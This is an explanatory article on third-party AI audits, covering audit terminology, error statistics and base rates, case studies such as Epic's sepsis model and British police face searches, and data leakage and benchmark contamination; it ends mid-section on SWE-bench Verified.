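# What a third-party AI audit must establish about process, inputs and error rates before its findings are accepted

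## What is a third-party AI audit, and who decides whether to accept it?

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, against stated requirements, by a person or organisation that neither built the system nor uses it. Auditors may look for problems such as racial bias in a hiring tool or weak security in a chatbot. In an accuracy audit, they examine how often the system is wrong, in which cases, and what evidence supports those findings. The people who decide whether to accept the findings, such as a judge or a hospital's purchasing department, usually had no part in the audit, and they cannot inspect the software themselves.

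The practice is older than today's AI. In 1951 American Airlines and IBM began work on SABRE, a computer reservation system, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book seats on most airlines. According to *Auditing Algorithms* by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), American's employees learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the company chose sorting rules that put its own flights there. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the top result was often a longer and more expensive American flight, and the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Department of Justice opened antitrust investigations. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the whole reason the airline had built the system. In 1984 the Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria, the weight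 of each criterion and the programmers' specifications to anyone who asked. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, credits an audit with discovering the bias, but on Sandvig and colleagues' account, people who worked with the screens noticed it before the official inquiries began. Later audits often began with outsiders too. In 2016, for example, journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Legislation followed in 2026, when Illinois required yearly independent audits of major developers of the most advanced AI and California passed two laws on who may act as an auditor. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers both states' laws.

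### The parts of an audit

Much of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from audits of how companies run themselves. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far it satisfies a set of criteria.

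Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags signs of tuberculosis, and a chain of clinics is thinking of buying it. The company is the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines. The audit criteria are the requirements the auditor judges the software against. For example, they might require that the software miss no more than 10 of every 100 people who have tuberculosis, and that the company retest each new version before releasing it. Audit evidence is any record, test result or interview that is relevant to those criteria and that someone else could verify.

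A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with a criterion. ISO calls it conformity or nonconformity, or compliance or non-compliance if the criterion is a legal requirement. The audit conclusion is the overall result, which the auditor reaches after considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit. A company could therefore fail on one criterion and still receive a favourable conclusion, and a reader who sees only the conclusion would not know about the failure. The audit client is whoever asked for the audit, which could be the software company, the clinics or a government agency. The client may not be the one who relies on the result.

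Because no auditor can look at everything, ISO advises auditors to gather evidence from samples, and notes that the confidence a conclusion deserves depends closely on how well they chose those samples. The amount of confidence an auditor undertakes to give, called the "level of assurance", varies from one audit to another. Auditors should also report any serious obstacles and any unresolved disagreements with the auditee. The aim is for two auditors working separately in similar circumstances to reach similar conclusions, which is a demanding standard for anyone auditing AI.

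ISO wrote this guidance for auditing management systems, the policies and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives, not for measuring how often a program misreads an X-ray. The guidance permits other uses if whoever plans the audit gives special thought to its objectives and the competence it requires. Someone who is good at checking whether a company follows its own procedures may know little about statistics or radiology. An audit team can bring in technical experts to fill that gap, though under ISO's definitions they do not act as auditors.

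### First, second and third parties

Who carries out the audit affects how far others can rely on it. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. The tuberculosis company's quality department might do this, or a consultant might do it on the company's behalf, so an outside examiner is not always a third party. In a second-party audit, the examiner has an interest in the organisation being audited, usually as a customer. The clinics, for example, could send their own radiologists to test the software. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent organisation. ISO includes government agencies and regulators in this group, as well as private firms that certify products or companies.

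An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays it. An auditor that hopes for another contract from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, even if the two are separate organisations. Anthropic, which develops large language models, proposed in June 2026 that outside evaluators of advanced AI should have no financial interest in the developer whose models they review. It also suggested using government money or a pooled fund, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer for their income. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces the proposal at length.

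### What an audit is not

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, and a benchmark run means testing a system on those cases and recording its score. The score may be good audit evidence, but the run is not an audit, because nobody has compared the score with a requirement. If a system scores 94% on a public collection of X-rays, the clinics still don't know whether 94% is good enough for their purpose, whether the patients in the collection resemble their own, or whether the company tested the version it now sells.

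People disagree more about internal reviews. The Marquand House Collective, in its 2026 book *Auditing AI*, defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system, which allows a company to audit itself. Diakopoulos (2026) quotes that definition in *Auditing AI Behavior* but is wary of how broad it is. On this view, whether an internal audit has any value for holding a company to account depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it, and "evaluation" or "assurance" would be a better word when the product team checks its own product. ISO, by contrast, counts first-party audits as audits. The disagreement is partly about wording, but a clinic manager who reads "audited" in a sales brochure is likely to assume that someone outside the company did the audit.

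A certificate is a short statement from a certifying body, normally issued after an audit, that a company or product meets a named standard. A clinic can learn from it which standard the company met and when, but seldom how many people with tuberculosis the software missed. If the certificate is for the company's management system, the auditor may never have measured the software's errors.

Official usage is looser than these distinctions suggest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover outside assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. The British government prefers "assurance", which in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, whether done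 by the developer, the organisation deploying the system, or a third party. A product can therefore come with a good deal of "assurance" but no third-party audit. (Auditors also use "assurance" more narrowly, for the degree of confidence a conclusion is meant to give.) The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy, but noted that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it.

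### Process, inputs and errors

An auditor of the tuberculosis software could report on the company's process for building and running it, the inputs that went into it, or the errors it makes.

To check process, the auditor reads the release log and sees that the company changed the software in March and skipped the retest that its own rules require, so the miss rate in the brochure applies only to the previous version. The auditor could not have learned this from the X-rays. Diakopoulos notes that audits of governance, meaning how an organisation manages its system, use methods closer to journalism or ethnography than to laboratory testing, because the auditor is trying to establish who knew what, and when.

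Suppose the company tested its software on 1,000 X-rays. To check these inputs, the auditor compares patient records and finds that 300 of the images come from people whose earlier X-rays the company had used to train the software. The software may have done well on those patients partly because of that training, and its miss rate on new patients could be higher.

To check the error rate, the auditor runs a new test on 200 people with confirmed tuberculosis whom the company has never encountered. The software misses 12 of them, or 6%, which is within the limit of 10%. But 9 of the 12 also have HIV, which can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. Only 40 people in the test have HIV, so the software misses more than a fifth of them, compared with 3 of the other 160. The software therefore passes if the criterion is worded to apply the limit to all patients together, but fails if it applies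 the limit to each group of patients.

The findings in one of the three reports can undermine those in another. If the March update changed how the software reads images, a careful error count on the old version is of little use to a clinic installing the new one. If the test images overlap with the training images, the miss rate is suspect, however precisely it is stated. The auditor could avoid both problems by running a fresh test on the current version, which is the best argument for testing over reviewing paperwork. But it has to be the right test, and the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

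### Who accepts the findings

An audit has an effect only when other people understand and apply the information it produces, a point Diakopoulos makes about accountability in general. For an audit of accuracy, those people are most often judges, regulators or buyers, and accepting the findings commits each of them to something different.

A judge accepts evidence by admitting it, which means allowing the court to consider it at all. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much weight it deserves. Suppose a patient sues a clinic after the software failed to flag her tuberculosis. A lawyer might offer the court either the software's reading of her X-ray or the auditor's report on the software. These are different kinds of evidence, and most of the law that courts have made on AI evidence concerns outputs such as the reading, not audit reports. An audit can still matter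 to an argument about the reading, because a court asked to trust a machine's output has good reason to ask how often the machine is wrong.

Courts have experience with one kind of audit that looks only at outcomes. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version for employment, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one under a name that suggests a white applicant and one under a name that suggests a Black applicant, and compare the replies without examining the employer's files or asking how a manager reached a decision. Litigants frequently use such studies in discrimination cases, so researchers keep the designs very plain. They assign the names at random and report simple percentages, "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them", as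 Sandvig and colleagues put it. These studies are a limited precedent for AI audits because the early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, without reaching a conclusion about any one landlord, whereas an AI audit nearly always concerns one system.

When a regulator accepts an accuracy claim, its decision applies to everyone. It may clear a product for sale or, after a complaint, close an inquiry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the most advanced AI models should go through technical testing and auditing as aircraft do, and that government should block or reverse the release of a model that falls short. Under such a scheme, a failed audit would keep the product from all its customers. A regulator clearing a product needs an audit done before release, which outside auditors can do only if the developer invites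 them in or a law gives them the right. An inquiry or a lawsuit can use the record of what the system did in practice.

A buyer accepts an audit by signing a contract, and sets its own standard of evidence. The clinics might accept fairly limited evidence if they can run the software alongside their own radiologists for a few months and cancel if it performs poorly, or they might insist on a warranty about the miss rate. The British government promotes assurance largely for buyers, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wants firms to be able to invest confidently in new AI products. Regulators, buyers and courts each decide separately, so clearance from a regulator does not oblige a clinic to buy the software, and a clinic's signature would do little to persuade a judge.

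These readers lack an agreed way to tell a sound audit from a poor one. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups made that complaint in a letter opposing AB 1405, one of the two bills that California later enacted. They asked for clear standards that would let companies, the public and the courts evaluate auditors' reports and rely on them, and called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The groups were trying to stop the bill, which is a reason to discount their claims somewhat. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose chair wrote the bill, largely agreed, reading the letter as a sign that the main obstacle was the lack of a robust framework for who may audit and by what standards.

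People disagree about what an auditor has to show. Some think good test results are enough. In their view, if the auditor has tried the software on a fair sample of new cases and counted the mistakes, it matters little how the company built it. Others think the count holds only for the cases, version and conditions tested, and that the auditor must also show how the system and the results were produced.

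## What does a single accuracy score leave out?

The test result people usually ask for is accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right. But two systems with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes, and if the condition they look for is rare, a highly accurate system can still be useless.

### Four counts

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. A program that never flags anybody is right about all 9,900 healthy people and wrong about the 100 ill ones, so it is 99% accurate. Another program catches 90% of the ill people and clears 95% of the healthy ones, with these results:

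| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

The main error statistics are all fractions made from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all cases | 94.95% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 5% |
| False negative rate | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | 10% |
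| Positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 15.4% |

The program that finds 90 ill people has a lower accuracy score than the one that finds none. A patient with a positive result will care most about the positive predictive value, which is low here because only 90 of the 585 flags are right. Healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among the healthy produces far more flags than a 90% success rate among the ill.

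The same mistakes can look common or very rare, depending on the denominator. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were right, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten wrong alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts. The false positive rate is much lower because it divides those ten by all the faces scanned, which implies roughly three million faces. Neither percentage measures how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

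### Thresholds and base rates

Programs of this sort usually calculate a score for each case and flag the case if the score passes a threshold, which the user can often change. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. The screening program might behave like this at three settings, of which the middle one is the setting used above:

| Threshold | Ill people caught, of 100 | Healthy people flagged, of 9,900 | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
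|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 99 | 98.7% | 41% |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 94.95% | 15% |
| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 80.2% | 5% |

The high setting is the most accurate of the three, but it misses 30 ill people. Switching to the middle setting finds 20 of them and adds 396 false alarms. That is probably a good trade if a flag leads to a cheap second test, and a bad one if it leads straight to surgery.

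The base rate, meaning how common the disease is among the people screened, matters just as much. If a program catches a share *h* of the ill and wrongly flags a share *f* of the healthy, and the base rate is *b*, the positive predictive value is *hb* ÷ (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Suppose the clinic keeps the middle setting but screens a group in which one person in ten is ill. Then 900 of the 1,350 flags are right, or 67%. In a group where one person in 1,000 is ill, about 9 of 509 are right, or under 2%. Accuracy stays between 94.5% and 95% throughout.

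So a company that tests its software on a ward full of sick patients can truthfully publish a higher positive predictive value than a screening clinic will get. The formula also requires *h* and *f* to be the same in both places, but they may differ because sicker patients can be easier or harder to classify.

### How far off a test result can be

All these rates are estimates from a limited number of cases. Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent tests and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. After *n* tests without an error, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free tests.

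When a test does turn up errors, the auditor can give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of such tests. Take a subgroup of 50 people in which the system makes 2 errors. The measured rate is 4%, and the interval is roughly 0.5% to 14%. At the lower end, a test would produce 2 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would produce 2 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. (The shortcut formula in many textbooks gives −1.4% to 9.4%, and no error rate can be negative.)

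For the tuberculosis software described earlier, which missed 12 of 200 people against a limit of 10%, the interval runs from about 3% to just over 10%. The software passes if the limit applies to the measured rate, but narrowly fails if the whole interval has to be within the limit. It missed 9 of the 40 patients who also had HIV, which gives an interval of about 11% to 38%. Forty patients were enough to establish a failure because the miss rate was so far above the limit. Small groups are much less useful for showing that a system is safe. To be 95% confident that the miss rate in a group is below 10%, an auditor needs at least 29 patients and no misses.

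An auditor who compares enough subgroups will also find some differences by luck. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

These calculations treat test cases as independent of each other, but they often aren't. Suppose the 300 error-free tests were X-rays of 100 patients, three from each. Software that reads a patient's first X-ray correctly will probably read the other two correctly as well, so they add less information than X-rays of new patients would. Statisticians allow for this with the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 2. The 300 X-rays then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the upper limit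 on the error rate doubles to 2%.

Repeated runs create the same problem. Some systems, such as chatbots, can give different answers to the same question, so auditors often ask it several times. Suppose an auditor asks a system 100 questions ten times each, and 20% of the 1,000 answers are wrong. If the auditor treats these as 1,000 separate cases, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But the ten answers to each question are a cluster, because a system that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again. With a *ρ* of 0.6, the true margin is 6.3 points, not much better than the 7.8 points from asking each question once. The extra runs show how consistent the system is, but the auditor needs more questions to learn how it would do on others.

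### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software, released a program in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the program's predictions for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. It measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The paper reported 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure.

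That measure covers every possible threshold, but a nurse responds to alerts set at one. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the program raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct. The program classified roughly 80% of stays correctly, whereas a program that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

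The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's comment that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the original program scored between 0.47, which is worse than guessing, and 0.83, which is quite good, in outside studies. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up at nine hospitals, where the program did worse if sepsis was more common or if more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The hospital's mix of patients therefore affected how well the program distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it, as well as how many of its alerts were right.

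Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they found the threshold at which the program caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

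| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest area under the curve, but its flags were right less often than those in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds don't transfer either, since a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The confidence interval for each area under the curve extends only about 0.01 either side, while the health systems differ by as much as 0.10. The interval accounts only for chance in which patients came in, so a narrow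 interval at one hospital is little guide to accuracy at the next.

The last two rows of the table describe the same program at the same thresholds. The program produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can have hundreds. If the researchers count each visit once, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. If they count every high score separately, sepsis followed within four hours of between 2% and 4% of them. A doctor deciding whom to put on a watchlist might want the per-visit figure, but the per-score figure would be more useful to a nurse who gets a phone alert for every high score.

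All these rates leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The program caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis.

The new version still did better than the old one at all four health systems. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still on the original.

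### Police face searches in Britain

British police can take a photo of an unknown suspect, from a doorbell camera for example, and search for similar faces among about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. A false positive is a search that returns someone even though the person in the photo is not in the database. This error can harm the person the software returns, who may become a suspect, but does no direct harm to the person in the photo.

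The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did the test, and the Home Office published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, in December 2025. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, along with some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

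With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, a success rate of 99.91% that hardly differed between groups. But without one, the software always returns somebody, so every search for a person who isn't in the database produces false matches. The laboratory therefore measured both kinds of error at five thresholds. The hit rate below is the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, and the other columns are false positive rates.

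| Threshold | Hit rate | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but the rate was close to zero for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people is itself an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in this test, but hit rates then differed by group, at 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

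The laboratory had about ten photos of each volunteer, so its searches were clustered. Its standard error for the overall false positive rate at 0.80 is 0.5 percentage points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give. The 95% interval for the 60 Black women is roughly 5% to 15%. The rate for white people is harder to estimate because they accounted for perhaps 1,600 searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is no more than about one false match. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. The laboratory's statistics leave little doubt that the difference is large, but there were so few errors among white women that the true multiple could be much lower or higher than 100.

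Each group's share of false matches also depends on the mix of people the police search for. When the laboratory assumed equal numbers from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches. When it used national arrest figures instead, their share fell to 9%, which was still high, though they were only about 1% of the people in those figures. White men were 69% of the people arrested but 29% of the false matches.

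The threshold used in real police work, and therefore the row of the table that applies to it, is not public. Wilding and Boffey asked the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council for the threshold, and both refused. The Home Office did disclose that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the overall false positive rate was at least 2.7%.

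The police had already tried a higher threshold. Police chiefs learned of the bias from the laboratory's work in September 2024, and the council raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias considerably. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the next month. The fall alone does not show how many of the lost matches were correct, which is needed to judge the decision. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face matches by March 2026.

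The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, which it called "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office defended the software's use by saying that trained officers check every match and look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory tested only the software, so its figures don't show whether officers do this. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know the results were merely leads and had made too few further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

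The tested version dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and reports that it has settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation in performance". Here "significant" means too large to put down to chance, so a small test can miss a real difference. One study of Essex Police's live facial recognition cameras found racial bias. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same technology and found that it recognised Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The force paused its use of the cameras, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study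 finds racial bias*.

### What NIST's tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit to it. In 2019 it found widespread differences in error rates between demographic groups, and these were much larger for false positives than for false negatives. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm. It also reports that the algorithms that treated groups most equally were among the most accurate. A buyer therefore doesn't necessarily have to give up accuracy to get more equal treatment.

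The current results are in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025 and cover one-to-one matching, in which the software decides whether two photos show the same person. To measure false positives, NIST compares photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that all of them have the same overall false positive rate, 3 wrong matches per 100,000 pairs. The tables also give each algorithm's lowest and highest false positive rates among the groups, and the ratio between them.

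NIST explains the two kinds of error differently. False negatives depend heavily on the photo. Poor lighting can leave dark-skinned faces underexposed, for example, and a camera at a fixed height gets a bad angle on very tall or short people. Better photography can reduce those errors. False positives differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. One possible cause is that the developer trained it on too few faces from that group.

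Some failures happen before matching, when a system doesn't detect a face. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes a 2025 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, in which some systems using older methods detected 99.7% of lighter-skinned faces but only about 76% of darker-skinned ones in certain realistic conditions. A system can't match a face to the wrong person if it never finds the face, so these failures can make a false positive rate look better. An auditor has to report them separately or explain how the totals include them. The National Physical Laboratory counted them as searches that returned nobody, and only one of its 3,513 searches for people in the database failed this way.

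One-to-one results also need care when the software searches a database. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, and comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match in a search of *N* photos is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. With *f* at one in ten million, that is 1.8% for 180,000 photos, the size of the British test, and 85% for 19 million, the size of the police database. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so this formula doesn't apply to them and only a search test can measure their errors. In either case, a false positive rate measured on 180,000 photos may not hold for a database a hundred times larger at the same threshold.

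### When one number is enough

Accuracy is the right measure if every mistake does the same amount of harm and the test cases match the ones the system will handle in use, including how common each kind is. The total harm from a system's errors is the number of false positives times the harm from each, plus the number of false negatives times the harm from each. If a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful, only the total number of errors matters, and accuracy ranks systems correctly.

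On that assumption, the screening program that never flags anyone is better, with 100 errors against 505. But if missing an illness is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, its weighted error total is 5,000, compared with 995 for the other program at its middle setting. The middle setting also beats the high setting (1,599) and the low setting (2,080). An auditor can supply the error counts, but someone else has to decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

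For some jobs, it is realistic to assume that all errors cost about the same. If a machine sorts parcels by postcode, a misread parcel costs about the same to redirect whichever digit was wrong. A post office that tests two such machines on a large random sample of a normal month's parcels can reasonably choose between them on error rates alone.

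## What must the audit establish about the data?

An auditor has to know about three sets of data: the training data the system learned from, the test data used to count its errors, and the live data it receives in use. Errors on the test data are a poor guide to errors on live data if the test cases were also in the training data, if they were labelled incorrectly, or if live cases are harder.

### What the system learned from

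An auditor of the tuberculosis software should ask which hospitals supplied the training X-rays, in which years and from which scanners. They should also ask how many of the patients had HIV, who decided which patients had tuberculosis, and which images the company excluded. A code for each patient is useful too, because it lets someone check whether any of the same people are in the test data. "A large, diverse set of images from partner hospitals" would be a bad answer, because it is too vague to compare with a clinic's own patients.

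A narrow training set does not by itself make a reported error rate wrong. The trouble starts when the company tests the software on the same narrow group, because the rate is then right for that group and probably too low for everyone else. According to *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained their models on the same 768 records, which came from Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s. Models built on such specific groups lost 0.06 to 0.11 in area under the curve on real-world populations. (The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado involved a similar mismatch, since the company trained its detector of AI-written text on academic writing and sold it for general use.)

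Training records can also contain clues that will be missing when the system makes real predictions. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Anyone taking them probably has the diagnosis already. Such a model does well in testing because the test records contain the same clue, but the clue is missing for the undiagnosed patients the model is meant for. The auditor can catch the problem by asking for a list of every input and when it becomes available, and having a doctor read it.

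### Leakage between training and test data

Kapoor and Narayanan count the blood pressure drugs as a form of leakage, which they define as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. In the most familiar form, information about the test cases gets into training. Here is how that can happen when researchers try to detect schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity:

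1. They record 28 people, half of whom have schizophrenia, for 12 minutes each.
2. To get more examples, they cut the recordings into ten-second pieces, about 2,000 in all.
3. They shuffle the pieces and set aside a tenth of them for testing, so almost everyone has pieces in both sets.
4. The model learns what each person's brain activity looks like and which people have the diagnosis.
5. In the test, the model gets a piece right because it resembles the same person's other pieces. With a new patient, that is no help.

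Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, tried this on a public data set of that size. Accuracy was 97.5% when they shuffled the pieces, but only 64.7% when they kept all of a person's pieces on the same side of the split. Random guessing would get 50%. They also reviewed 119 evaluations from 95 published articles. They found leakage in 74 evaluations and none in 25, and the other 20 were not described well enough to tell. Median accuracy was 97% in the evaluations with leakage and 86% in those without. Those studies also differed in other ways, so the experiment on a single data set is better evidence of what leakage does. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes a similar experiment on brain scans, in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when researchers divided the scans by person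 instead of by slice.

In 2022 Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 329 papers. By May 2024 the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* included 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These totals don't show what share of all papers have leakage, because the reviewed fields aren't a random sample and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Kapoor and Narayanan did examine code and data for papers on civil war prediction. Every paper that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, had leakage. Once they fixed it, the complex models did not do substantially better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so an auditor who reads only a developer's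 test report would probably miss similar ones.

Some kinds of leakage do much more damage than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on 2,047 data sets. Rescaling the numbers before splitting the data, which textbooks often warn against, changed the area under the curve by at most 0.005. Reporting only the best test result added about 0.04, whether the choice was among several models or among ten random starting points for one model. The data sets were tables, so the sizes of these effects may differ for images or text.

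A company can also bias its results by using the test set to choose between versions of its software. This is easy to overlook because no test case enters the training set. Suppose it builds 20 versions, all with a true error rate of 10%, and tests each on 200 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the lowest measured error rate will be about 6%. The auditor should ask how many versions the company tried on the test set, and be suspicious if nobody kept count.

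Even researchers who look for leakage can miss it. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of brain tumour scans, first estimated that leakage had inflated its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. After a more complete search for duplicate images and a better comparison, it raised the estimate to between 3 and 8 points.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test material. It is a particular problem for large language models because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, which also hosts most public benchmarks.

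SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model has to fix each bug, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

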